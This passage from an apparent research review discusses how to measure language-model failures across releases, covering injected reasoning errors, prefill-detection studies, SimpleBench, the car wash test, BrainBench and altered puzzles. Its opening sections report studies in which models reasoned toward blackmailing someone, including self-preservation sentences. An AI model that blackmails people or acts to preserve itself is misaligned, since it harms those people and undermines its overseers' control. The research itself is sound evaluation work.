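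Sentences the same model wrote in other traces worked no better than handwritten ones, so a sentence has to fit what comes before it as well as match the model's style. But handwritten sentences changed the plan in the next few lines in 64.7% of blackmail traces and on-policy sentences in 67.4%, a smaller difference than in their final effects. This suggests that models often returned to their original plan later.

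If wrong steps in mathematics behave like these sentences, handwritten errors will make models seem better at recovering than they are. But the finding may not apply to arithmetic, since choosing whether to blackmail someone is quite different from adding two numbers. GPT-4o-mini had calculated a sum as 56, yet it readily used a tester's 54 in its next calculation.

### Do models recognize edited text?

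A model may also recover because it suspects that someone has changed its text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how well models recognize such edits. They used harmless questions about preferences, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games, because a model might reject a harmful statement for its content alone. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, inserted text in favor of the other option, and let the model continue. They then asked the model whether any of the earlier text was not its own.

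Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of the edits that opposed its preference, depending on where they were, and never flagged unedited text. It detected edits to its reasoning most often, and with stronger prompting it detected 95% of them. For closed models that don't accept an edited trace, the testers imitated one in the visible answer.

Detecting an edit and resisting it often did not occur together. After edits to its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted preference in 48.6% of cases. In about half of those cases it did not flag the text as foreign, and in another 11% of all cases it flagged the text but followed it. Unusual style mainly affected whether models flagged an edit, while a conflict with their usual preference mainly affected whether they returned to that preference. Asking a model about tampering therefore misses some trials in which an edit changed its behavior.

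Some detection depends on accidents of the test setup. In transcripts of coding tasks, the harness had added hidden formatting tags to messages from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often models denied writing the messages. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. Without its own transcripts as a control, its answers could have looked like excellent detection.

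This evidence doesn't show how often models recognize an injected arithmetic error as foreign. Such an error may be harder to recognize than an opinion the model doesn't hold. But at least one model recognizes inserted text well enough that testers can't assume this has no effect on how it recovers from injected errors.

### Controls that narrow the gap

A tester can rule out answers that never depended on the trace by cutting it just before the fault and asking for the final answer immediately, as Lanham and colleagues did in a related test. If the model already answers correctly, recovery on that item is weak evidence of error correction. The tester should also confirm that following the fault would change the answer, as Yee and colleagues did by hand. For agents, the tester needs to know whether the model saw contrary evidence in time, which SSCBench records.

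Wang and colleagues recommend making inserted text more realistic and reporting detection and resistance separately. In a fault test, this means matching the model's usual format, removing hidden tags, and asking about tampering only after the model has answered, since the question could prompt it to recheck. Asking the same question about unedited traces measures how often the model wrongly reports tampering.

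The best alternative to injecting invented errors is to use the model's own. A tester can generate many traces, find the mistakes in them, and have the model continue several times from each mistake, with continuations from just before it as a baseline. If the model reaches the right answer in six of eight continuations from before the mistake and two of eight from after it, the mistake probably caused most of the failures that followed it. The tester can then put a different wrong number at the same step. If the model recovers from that number much more often, the particular error caused the extra failures. If it recovers from neither, the step itself may be hard for the model.

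Collecting a model's own mistakes takes a lot of computation when they are rare. If a model gets a step wrong once in 500 attempts, collecting 50 examples takes about 25,000 attempts. Macar and colleagues, who generated 100 continuations for each sentence they studied, name the computation required as the main limitation of their approach.

They developed a method for a further complication, which is that a model may write a sentence again after a tester removes it. They remove it repeatedly until its content stays away, and count the attempts as the sentence's "resilience". They then measure the sentence's importance as

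importance = D_KL[p(outcome | content absent) ‖ p(outcome | sentence present)],

where p is the distribution of final outcomes and D_KL is a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero if they are identical. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about self-preservation stayed away after about one to four attempts and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more.

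The same method could help distinguish a slip from a more stable mistake. If a tester deletes "48 + 37 = 75" and has the model redo the step many times, and it nearly always writes 85, the original error was probably due to chance in sampling. If it often writes 75 again, the model tends to get this sum wrong, and how it recovers from errors it rarely makes is weak evidence of how it will handle this one.

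A tester who wants to count errors can also measure the checker's detection rate on natural errors. In the opening example, suppose people carefully mark 50 natural errors in a random sample of traces, without seeing the checker's results, and the checker has found 20 of them. Its detection rate is 40%, so the 40 natural errors it found in the whole collection give an estimated total of 100, with a 95% range of roughly 74 to 145. That range is wider than the one from the injected errors, but it contains the true total. If the people marking errors miss the same subtle ones as the checker, even this estimate will be too low.

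## Which failures on fixed questions have lasted across releases?

The simplest way to track which questions models get wrong is to give every new release the same questions, with the same prompt and answer key. A tester who keeps the result for each question can then easily count persistent failures and negative flips.

However, fixed questions become less useful over time. They can leak into training data, and a right answer may then show only that the model has seen the question before. Once new releases answer most of a set correctly, few failures are left to track, and a larger share of those may come from ambiguous questions.

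Most leaderboards publish only an average score, which limits what an outsider can infer. If the old release misses a share e₁ of the questions and the new one misses e₂, the share p that both miss satisfies

max(0, e₁ + e₂ − 1) ≤ p ≤ min(e₁, e₂).

If an old release misses 80% of the questions and a new one misses 60%, they must share errors on at least 40% of the questions, because the two error rates add up to 140%. If they miss 20% and 15%, they may have no errors in common, or the new release may fail only where the old one did. Average scores therefore can't prove that any failures persisted unless the two error rates add up to more than 100%.

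### SimpleBench from o1-preview to Claude Fable 5.1

*Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* introduces SimpleBench, a set of over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and trick wording. The developers keep most of the questions private to limit leakage. *SimpleBench*, a description by the research group Epoch AI, lists 213 questions with six options each. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is its average accuracy. The standard prompt asks the model to think step by step and pick the most realistic answer.

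Random guessing would score 16.7%. GPT-4o scored 17.8%, and GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%. Guessing alone would hardly produce a score that far below chance, so GPT-4o mini must pick some wrong options more often than the right one.

OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest among the first 13 models, at 41.7%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro later reached 62.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4%. Doroshenko, who lists new benchmark leaders in a newsletter, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%.

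The latest figures come second-hand from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's page that lists the leaderboard as of September 8, 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, both above the human baseline of 83.7%, while the standard GPT-6 Astra was just below it at 83.6%. Tabbit marks these figures as unverified because it could not recheck the original.

Tabbit's figures also seem to conflict with the introduction on SimpleBench's website, which lists Claude Fable as the top model with 81.9% and ranks people above every model tested. But that introduction has been out of date before. It still mentioned 13 models and o1-preview's 41.7% when the leaderboard below it had more than 50 entries, with Gemini 3 Pro in first place. Tabbit's figures are therefore probably right.

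It is unclear whether models have really overtaken people on these questions, because the human baseline comes from only nine participants. According to Tabbit, they were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly chosen questions. That makes 225 answers for 213 questions, an average of about one per question.

If the nine scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% range for the human average would run from about 76% to 91%. Ten points is plausible because, with only 25 questions, chance alone would give nine equally able people a standard deviation of about 7. The 95% range includes every leading score from Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4% to Fable 5.1's 86.6%. The baseline therefore can't identify which release caught up with people, though it does show that they did far better than o1-preview. With one reader per question, it also can't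 show whether a wrong answer came from a careless reader or a bad question.

### Did GPT-5.2 do worse than GPT-5?

Scores have not risen with every release. Aigazine, a news site, reported that GPT-5.2 scored 45.8% on SimpleBench, compared with 61.6% for the older GPT-5 Pro. SimpleBench's leaderboard also lists 61.6% for GPT-5 Pro, but the GPT-5.2 score comes only from Aigazine's report.

Comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5 Pro also exaggerates the fall, because GPT-5 Pro is a more expensive version that does more computation for each answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, both at high reasoning effort, are closer equivalents, and they scored 56.7% and 53.2%. If Aigazine's figure is right, GPT-5.2 did 10.9 points worse than GPT-5 and 7.4 points worse than GPT-5.1.

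With 213 questions and five runs each, randomness in the answers would shift the difference between two scores by at most about 4 points in 95% of repetitions. The drop of 3.5 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 could therefore be chance, but the further drop to GPT-5.2 is too large for chance to explain. That drop could still come from lower reasoning effort rather than a weaker model.

These scores don't show which questions the models missed. GPT-4o missed 82.2% of the questions and o1-preview missed 58.3%, so by the formula above, both must have missed at least 40.5% of the same benchmark questions. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 had error rates of 18.1% and 13.4%, so their shared failures could be anywhere from 0% to 13.4%.

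Averaging over five runs also hides whether a model misses the same questions each time. Fable 5.1's score implies about 143 wrong answers out of 1,065. They could come from 29 questions that it misses in nearly every run, which would suggest a stable failure, or from 143 questions that it misses once each, which would suggest an unreliable model.

### The car wash test

A benchmark can also be a single question. In the car wash test, a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks the model whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The question was already circulating online in February 2026, when Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, put it to 53 of them. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason.

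In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Asked once, only 11 gave the correct answer, "drive". The other 42 mostly said that 50 meters is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right sometimes, and 33 were never right.

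Ten runs are much better than one, but a model that is right 74% of the time still has about a 5% chance of ten successes in a row. Wunderlich's description of the five models as reliable therefore goes a little beyond the evidence. By the same calculation, a model with no successes in ten runs could still be right as often as one time in four.

The single run misclassified models in both directions. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, failed it and then passed six of ten later runs. Perplexity's Sonar passed it and then failed all ten. Sonar's reasoning in the first run was that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and driving therefore pollutes less. Its later answers contained the same argument but concluded that one should walk. A tester who compared only the final answers would have counted Sonar's first run as a success, and could then have mistaken a later version's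 failure for a regression.

Because Wunderlich tested several generations from the same companies, the results allow a rough comparison across releases:

| Company | Older releases | Newer releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 0 of 10 | Claude Opus 4.6: 10 of 10 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 4 of 10 | Gemini 3 Pro: 10 of 10 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 7 of 10 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2: 0 of 10 each |
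| Zhipu | GLM-4.7: 6 of 10 | GLM-5: 8 of 10 |

The change at Anthropic is a clear fix, and the change at OpenAI is a clear negative flip. If GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were equally good at the question, a split as uneven as seven successes to none would occur about three times in a thousand. The improvement from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI's models did worse over time on this question and reportedly on SimpleBench too, which makes both declines a little more credible. But Wunderlich used every company's default settings. If the newer OpenAI models reason less by default, that alone could explain both declines.

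### How people answered, and what 71.5% means

Rapidata, a company that collects people's answers online, asked 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which succeeded seven times in ten, was about as reliable as the average person.

Those two numbers measure different things, however. GPT-5's 70% is how often one model answers correctly when asked the same question repeatedly. The human figure is the share of people who answered correctly when asked once, and most of them would probably give the same answer again. If one person always answers "drive" and another always answers "walk", they average 50%, but neither switches between answers as GPT-5 does.

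With 10,000 answers, the 71.5% figure has a random error of less than one percentage point, making it far more precise than SimpleBench's baseline. But some participants may not have read the question. If everyone who read it chose "drive" and the rest answered at random, 57% of participants would have to have not read it. That seems too many, so some people who read the question probably chose "walk". Still, the share of attentive readers who chose "drive" is likely higher than 71.5%.

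### Later car wash tests show how much the prompt matters

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same question with a distance of 100 meters, 20 times under each of six prompts. With the question alone, the model never recommended driving. Telling it what role to play made no difference. Telling it about the user's car, including where it was parked, raised the success rate to 30%.

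A "STAR" prompt, which makes the model write out the situation, task, action and result in that order, raised accuracy to 85% without adding any facts about the car. Jo's explanation is that the model has to state the goal before it recommends anything, and stating the goal of washing the car brings up the need to have the car at the car wash. Combining STAR with the details about the user gave 95%, and a prompt with every element gave 100%.

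The model therefore had the knowledge it needed but usually failed to apply it. Some of Wunderlich's answers suggest the same. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that one might need to drive the car into the wash but still chose "walk".

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeats the test on the next release, Claude Sonnet 4.6. With STAR alone, the model recommended driving in all 20 trials and in all 100 further trials. When the same STAR instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, the model recommended driving in none of 20 trials with one version of that prompt and in six of 20 with another.

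A tester who used STAR alone would report a rise from 85% for Sonnet 4.5 to 100% for Sonnet 4.6. If the tester switched to a long product prompt for Sonnet 4.6, they could instead report a fall from 85% to zero. That would look like a severe negative flip, even though Sonnet 4.6 can answer the question.

A right answer can also be misleading, as the trials with six successes show. The scoring program checked separately whether each response recommended driving and whether it said the car has to be at the car wash. Seven of the 20 responses said the car has to be there, but only two of those seven also recommended driving. In the other four successes, the model recommended driving without giving that reason. The program relied on fixed word patterns, so it may have misread some responses, but the model's reasoning and recommendation often didn't match.

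The car wash question is also now too well known to be a good test on its own, because a later release that answers it correctly may have been trained on it.

### BrainBench and questions of the same kind

Similar questions can show whether a fix extends beyond the famous example. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories. One category has variations on the car wash question, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street, or whether to walk or sail to a dock that will repair your boat. Another covers broken devices, such as whether to google the solution or call your provider when your internet connection is down.

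Tang tested four Claude and four GPT models without extra instructions, and a language model graded the answers. GPT-4o scored 39.7%, GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (a mode in which it reasons before answering) scored highest, at 80.3%.

On the car wash category, GPT-4o got every answer wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but scored only 73%, and 67% with extended thinking. It had answered the original car wash question correctly in all ten of Wunderlich's runs, so the failure persisted on other questions of the same kind after the original had been fixed.

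Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, but the published totals are out of 300, which means three times. The category results are also consistent with three, since some change by 26.7 percentage points, which is 4 answers out of 15 and would be impossible with 50 answers per category. Each category result is therefore based on 15 answers to five questions, and the difference between 73% and 67% for Opus 4.6 is a single answer.

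The same caution applies to Tang's finding that reasoning sometimes hurts performance. Extended thinking raised the total scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points each, but it lowered GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics by 26.7 points. Tang suggests that the longer reasoning replaced initially correct conclusions with wrong ones. This may happen, but the drop comes from only four answers on five questions, which is weak evidence for that explanation.

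BrainBench has one advantage over SimpleBench for tracking failures, which is that Tang also reports how many questions each model answered correctly every time, so we can estimate how many it never answered correctly. GPT-5.4 gave 212 right answers, and 189 of them came from the 63 questions it got right all three times. The other 23 came from the remaining 37 questions, with at most two per question. GPT-5.4 was therefore sometimes right on 12 to 23 of those questions and never right on 14 to 25.

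| Model | Always right | Sometimes right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 19–38 | 35–54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 12–23 | 14–25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | 74 | 10–19 | 7–16 |

The number of questions that OpenAI's model got wrong in all three attempts fell by at least ten between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. A model that answers a question correctly a third of the time will still fail all three attempts about 30% of the time, so some of the questions in the last column are probably within the model's ability.

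All eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, answered the same three questions wrong in every run, so these failures are persistent in the strict sense. The 24 wrong answers out of 24 are hard to attribute to chance, but a mistake in the answer key would produce the same result. Tang says the questions are trivially easy for people but did not test any, so nobody has shown that people would give the expected answers to these three.

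On questions with several negations, GPT-4o mini scored 73%, while the newer GPT-5.4 with extended thinking scored 47%. The difference is four answers, which is too small to establish a decline, but it shows why a rise in the total score doesn't imply progress in every category.

### Older failures on newer models

Some well-known failures date from 2023 and 2024, several model generations ago. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) started from the fact that developers train language models to predict likely text. If this training shapes how models solve problems, they should do better when the right answer is a likely sentence, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter.

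One such task is decoding a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and only 13% of those that were unlikely ones.

McCoy and colleagues also tested o1 in 2024, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it used fewer reasoning tokens on likely messages. Training for reasoning had made the failure less frequent, but the pattern that *Embers of Autoregression* predicted remained. If anything, the gap between likely and unlikely messages was wider in percentage points than before. Both models are now old, and o1's result does not show whether a current reasoning model still has the gap.

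*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a model that has learned "A is B" often can't recall that B is A. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent, it named the child in only 33%. The best-known example was Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

That example is no longer a good retest, because so many people have written about it that newer models may have learned the fact in both directions. A fairer test would be to repeat, with a new release, the experiment in which Berglund and colleagues also trained models on statements about invented people and then asked for the facts in reverse. The new release should also answer without writing a reasoning trace, because a reasoning model might find the child by listing celebrities and recalling each one's parents, which would hide the reversal curse without removing it.

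In 2024, GPT-4o and other models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry" as two. Models receive words as tokens rather than as individual letters. Reasoning models can get around this by spelling the word out before counting. But because "strawberry" has become the standard example, a correct count of its r's doesn't show that a model can count letters in general. Testing that would require giving each release the same large set of less familiar words.

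Newer language models make fewer errors on standard questions about what other people believe. In one test, a closed container has a misleading label, and the model has to predict what someone who has not looked inside will expect to find. Song and colleagues report in a survey that GPT-3 mostly failed such tests and that GPT-4o and o1-mini can solve many of them. Small changes to the questions still cause errors, and the newer models do worse when they have to predict what a person will do or follow beliefs through a conversation. Because the survey draws on many separate studies, it shows progress on these kinds of questions but not whether later models still fail the same items.

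The table lists the latest result discussed here for each failure.

| Failure | First report | Latest test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday and trick questions (SimpleBench) | o1-preview, 41.7% right | Claude Fable 5.1, 86.6%, unverified | Shrank |
| The car wash question | 42 of 53 models wrong in one run | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0% to 100% right depending on the prompt | Gone in some releases, but depends on the prompt |
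| Questions like the car wash (BrainBench) | GPT-4o, 0% right | Claude Opus 4.6, 73% | Shrank |
| Three BrainBench questions | GPT-4o, always wrong | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, always wrong | Stayed, if the answer key is right |
| Decoding unlikely messages | GPT-4, 13% right (51% for likely ones) | o1, 47% (92% for likely ones) | Shrank, but the gap stayed |
| Reversal curse | GPT-4, 33% right (79% in the other direction) | No comparable result | Open |
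| Letter counting | GPT-4o, often wrong on "strawberry" | No comparable result | Open |
| Standard tests of others' beliefs | GPT-3, mostly wrong | GPT-4o and o1-mini, many right | Shrank, but rewording still causes errors |

Only the car wash question and the three unsolved BrainBench questions can be compared item by item across releases. The entries for SimpleBench, ciphers, others' beliefs and questions similar to the car wash question rely on aggregate scores or general summaries. These show that failures became less common, but not whether newer models fail on the same items as older ones.

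## What do altered and newly generated problems show?

A tester can check whether a model is remembering an answer or working it out by altering a well-known problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. The tester can also write a rule from which a program generates new problems, and then track one class of failure across releases without reusing any item.

### Two kinds of edit to one puzzle

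In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and one of the three. If he leaves them unattended, the wolf will eat the goat, or the goat will eat the cabbage. He needs seven crossings. He takes the goat over, returns, takes the wolf over, brings the goat back, takes the cabbage over, returns, and takes the goat over again. The table shows four ways to edit the puzzle.

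| Edit | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rename | The farmer has a fox, a hen and a sack of corn | Seven crossings |
| Reword | "Besides the farmer, there is space for a single item" | Seven crossings |
| Add an irrelevant clause | The farmer bought the boat last spring | Seven crossings |
| Make the puzzle trivial | The boat holds the farmer and everything he has | One crossing |

Changing the names in a problem, rewording it, or adding an irrelevant clause does not change the correct answer. A model that has memorized the original answer can pass these versions without solving the problem, so success on them is weak evidence of reasoning. A failure is more informative because it shows that the model's answer depends on details that should not matter.

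When the puzzle is made trivial, seven crossings is no longer the correct answer. A model that still gives it has probably recalled the original puzzle, although it may have overlooked the change. Putting the same trivial problem in a new setting helps to distinguish these explanations. For example, a teacher might have to drive three quarrelsome children across town in a car that seats them all. If the model answers "one trip" here but "seven crossings" for the farmer, the familiar wording probably misled it.

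Many benchmarks instead use templates that keep the method and change the numbers. If the library has 63 and 52 books on its shelves instead of 48 and 37, the answer is 18 boxes, and a model that repeats the original answer of 12 is wrong. But new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, and then a lower score doesn't show that the model had memorized the original.

### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

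This problem affects GSM-Symbolic (2024), the best-known test of this kind, which turns GSM8K questions into templates and fills in other names and numbers. According to *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), these changes significantly lowered models' scores. The original paper tested 25 models, reported consistent drops, and concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-evaluated that conclusion with 20 open-weight models. Its analysis gives every question its own level of difficulty, so many variants of one hard question don't count as many independent failures. With the original prompt format, performance changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models. The results for the other 12 are compatible with no change but don't prove there was none.

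Długosz and colleagues also found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic tend to be larger than those in GSM8K, contrary to its developers' claims. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for the two distributions was 0.12, which means that the share of numbers below any given cutoff differs by up to 12 percentage points. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from harder arithmetic.

The eight affected models also failed in different ways. Some matched numbers to the wrong quantities, some made arithmetic mistakes, and some did worse when given two tasks at once. A tester therefore needs to analyze a lower score on altered questions further before attributing it to memorization.

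### Typos, padding and paraphrases

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks while keeping the answers fixed. The edits included typos, extra spaces, quotation marks around the question, added personas and paraphrases by GPT-4o. The table shows average accuracy in percent when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Loss in points |
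|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 56.2 | 53.9 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 58.4 | 56.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 52.6 | 2.1 |

Typos and other changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 3.2 points and GPT-5's by 5.5 points. GPT-5 had to reply with a single letter after minimal reasoning, so its result may not apply to normal use. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, but only slightly less sensitive to the changes. The most harmful word edits lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points with written reasoning and by 2.8 points without.

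These averages understate how many answers change, because an edit can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance of the results into two parts. If Yᵢⱼ is 1 when the model answers question i correctly in wording j, and 0 otherwise, then

Var(Y) = Varᵢ(meanⱼ Yᵢⱼ) + meanᵢ(Varⱼ Yᵢⱼ).

The first term measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much the wording changes the result on the same question. Suppose a model sees two questions in four wordings each. It gets the first question right every time and the second right twice. Its average scores on the questions are 1 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.0625. The variances within the questions are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. Wording accounts for 0.125 of the total variance of 0.1875, or two thirds.

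In the actual results, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. The calculation assumes a model always gives the same answer to the same input, so if GPT-5's answers vary from run to run, the calculation attributes some of that variation to wording.

Llama 3.3-70B is a later release of Llama 3.1-70B, so this pair shows what an update changed. The score on the original questions rose by 2.2 points, but the loss from the edits stayed at 2.3. With worked examples in the prompt, the loss went from 1.7 to 2.2 points. The newer release answered more questions correctly without becoming less sensitive to wording. (Han and colleagues tried to locate such rewording failures inside three other models, with mixed results.)

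### Familiar puzzles with new answers

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles for *PHANTOM RECALL*, changing the answer each time. In one, a man can escape if he measures out four liters of water, but one of his jugs already contains exactly four liters, so he doesn't need to pour anything. The researchers call it "phantom recall" when a model repeats the original puzzle's solution even though it no longer fits.

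They tested eleven models and describe the leading ones as nearly perfect on the original problems, but give no figures. On the variants, the six closed models scored between 29.5% (GPT-4o) and 59.7% (o3), and the five open models between 22.1% (Mistral) and 49.7% (Qwen). A longer prompt that prohibited memorized solutions and asked for a final check raised the open models' scores by 5 to 10 points.

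The true scores may be somewhat higher, because some of the expected answers are debatable. One variant asks for the probability that three ants on a triangle collide if they all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The expected answer is zero, but several models answered 3/4, which is correct if each ant picks a direction at random. A person could also read the odd phrase as a mistake in the wording of the original puzzle.

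Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also compare pairs of models on the same variants. They present these as comparisons of thinking and non-thinking models, but two pairs also compare an older model with a newer one from the same company.

| Result on the 149 variants | GPT-4o, then o3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41 | 44 |
| Only the newer model right (fix) | 48 | 37 |
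| Only the older model right (negative flip) | 3 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 57 | 43 |

The persistence rate is 54% in both pairs (57/105 for OpenAI and 43/80 for Anthropic), but the negative flip rate is 7% (3/44) for OpenAI and 36% (25/69) for Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher overall but missed over a third of the variants that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved. Each model answered each variant only once, so some of these flips may be due to chance. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the newer release from that of its thinking mode.

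In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) altered 97 puzzles to make them trivial and called the results "unpuzzles". One of the original puzzles describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both change to the third color. The solver must determine whether all the chameleons can end up the same color.

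The chameleons can't all become the same color. Every meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Since −1 and +2 differ by 3, the remainders after dividing the counts by 3 all shift by the same amount. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always stay different from each other. If all the chameleons had one color, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder, which is impossible.

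The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each can meet one of the 15 yellow ones and both turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that all the chameleons can end up the same color, but it reached this answer by checking remainders and finding no contradiction, which doesn't prove that a solution exists. Checking only the final answer would have missed that o1 had reused the argument from the original puzzle.

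The table gives the percentage of right answers for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |

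All ten models did worse on the trivial versions of the puzzles than on the originals. The gap was smaller for each company's newer models than for its older ones, but it didn't close. Human annotators found material from the original puzzle or its solution in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 answers to the trivial versions and 38 of o1's. In 22 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer that contained almost the entire original solution.

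For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also moved the trivial version to a new setting. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. All nine models in this comparison did better in the new setting, which suggests that the familiar wording had misled them, but the wording doesn't explain all the lost points. On these puzzles, o1 scored 77% on the originals, 50% on the trivial versions and 59% in the new setting, so it regained only 9 of the 27 points it had lost. GPT-4o regained 19 of 25 points. o3 had lost none, scoring 73% on the originals and 75% on the trivial versions.

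### Generated problems and failures that move

A program that generates problems can also calculate their answers and make the problems longer or more complicated. In one generated task from Malek and colleagues, the model has to count how often certain words occur in a paragraph. With three words to count and the longer of the two main paragraph sizes, GPT-4o solved half of the tasks within five attempts, and o1 solved 95%. But o1 fell below 40% when the paragraphs were more than ten times as long. Without those longer paragraphs, the failure would have seemed practically fixed in o1.

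Failures often move like this when a task consists of many small steps. If a model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability qⁿ. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln q.

This is 69 steps when q = 0.99 and 693 steps when q = 0.999. A release that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step therefore handles tasks about ten times as long, but it still fails on tasks that are long enough.

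Suppose one release counts reliably to 50 and the next to 200. Whether a tester records a difference between them depends on the length of the test.

| Length of the test | Older release | Newer release | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Right | Right | Lasting success |
| 100 | Wrong | Right | Fix |
| 500 | Wrong | Wrong | Persistent failure |

All three results are correct, but none of them shows that the limit rose from 50 to 200. The tester can only show this by measuring accuracy at many lengths and comparing the two curves.

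Curves also prevent false conclusions about which model is better. In another generated task, the model gets a logical formula and has to pick which of four assignments of "true" and "false" to its propositions makes it true. Depth is the number of nesting levels in the formula. The table gives accuracy in percent for formulas with eight different propositions, where guessing would score 25%.

| Depth | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
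|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| 8 | 45 | 28 | 78 | 80 |
| 12 | 35 | 38 | 38 | 43 |

At depth 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 look equally good, and at depth 12 both are close to guessing. Only the test at depth 8 shows a large difference between them. If the pass mark were 90% at depth 4, GPT-4o would fail and the other three models would pass, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than GPT-4o at the greater depths.

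### Counting until the model fails

Dai and Fan (2026), in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, tested 126 model variants to find the point at which each one fails. They switched off tools, gave each model a list such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many items it contained. The task requires no factual knowledge, and a tester can make the list any length.

The test begins with lists of about 32 items. At each level L, it uses 16 random lengths between 0.8L and 1.2L. The model passes if its average error is below 5% of L, and the test then moves on to longer lists. When the model fails, the test searches for the limit between the longest level passed and the shortest failed. Always answering L would not pass, because lengths spread evenly over this range differ from L by 10% on average.

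Most models counted exactly up to a limit and then failed suddenly. Beyond the limit, they often gave round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was very different. Google's Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items and then repeatedly answered 60, and later 100.

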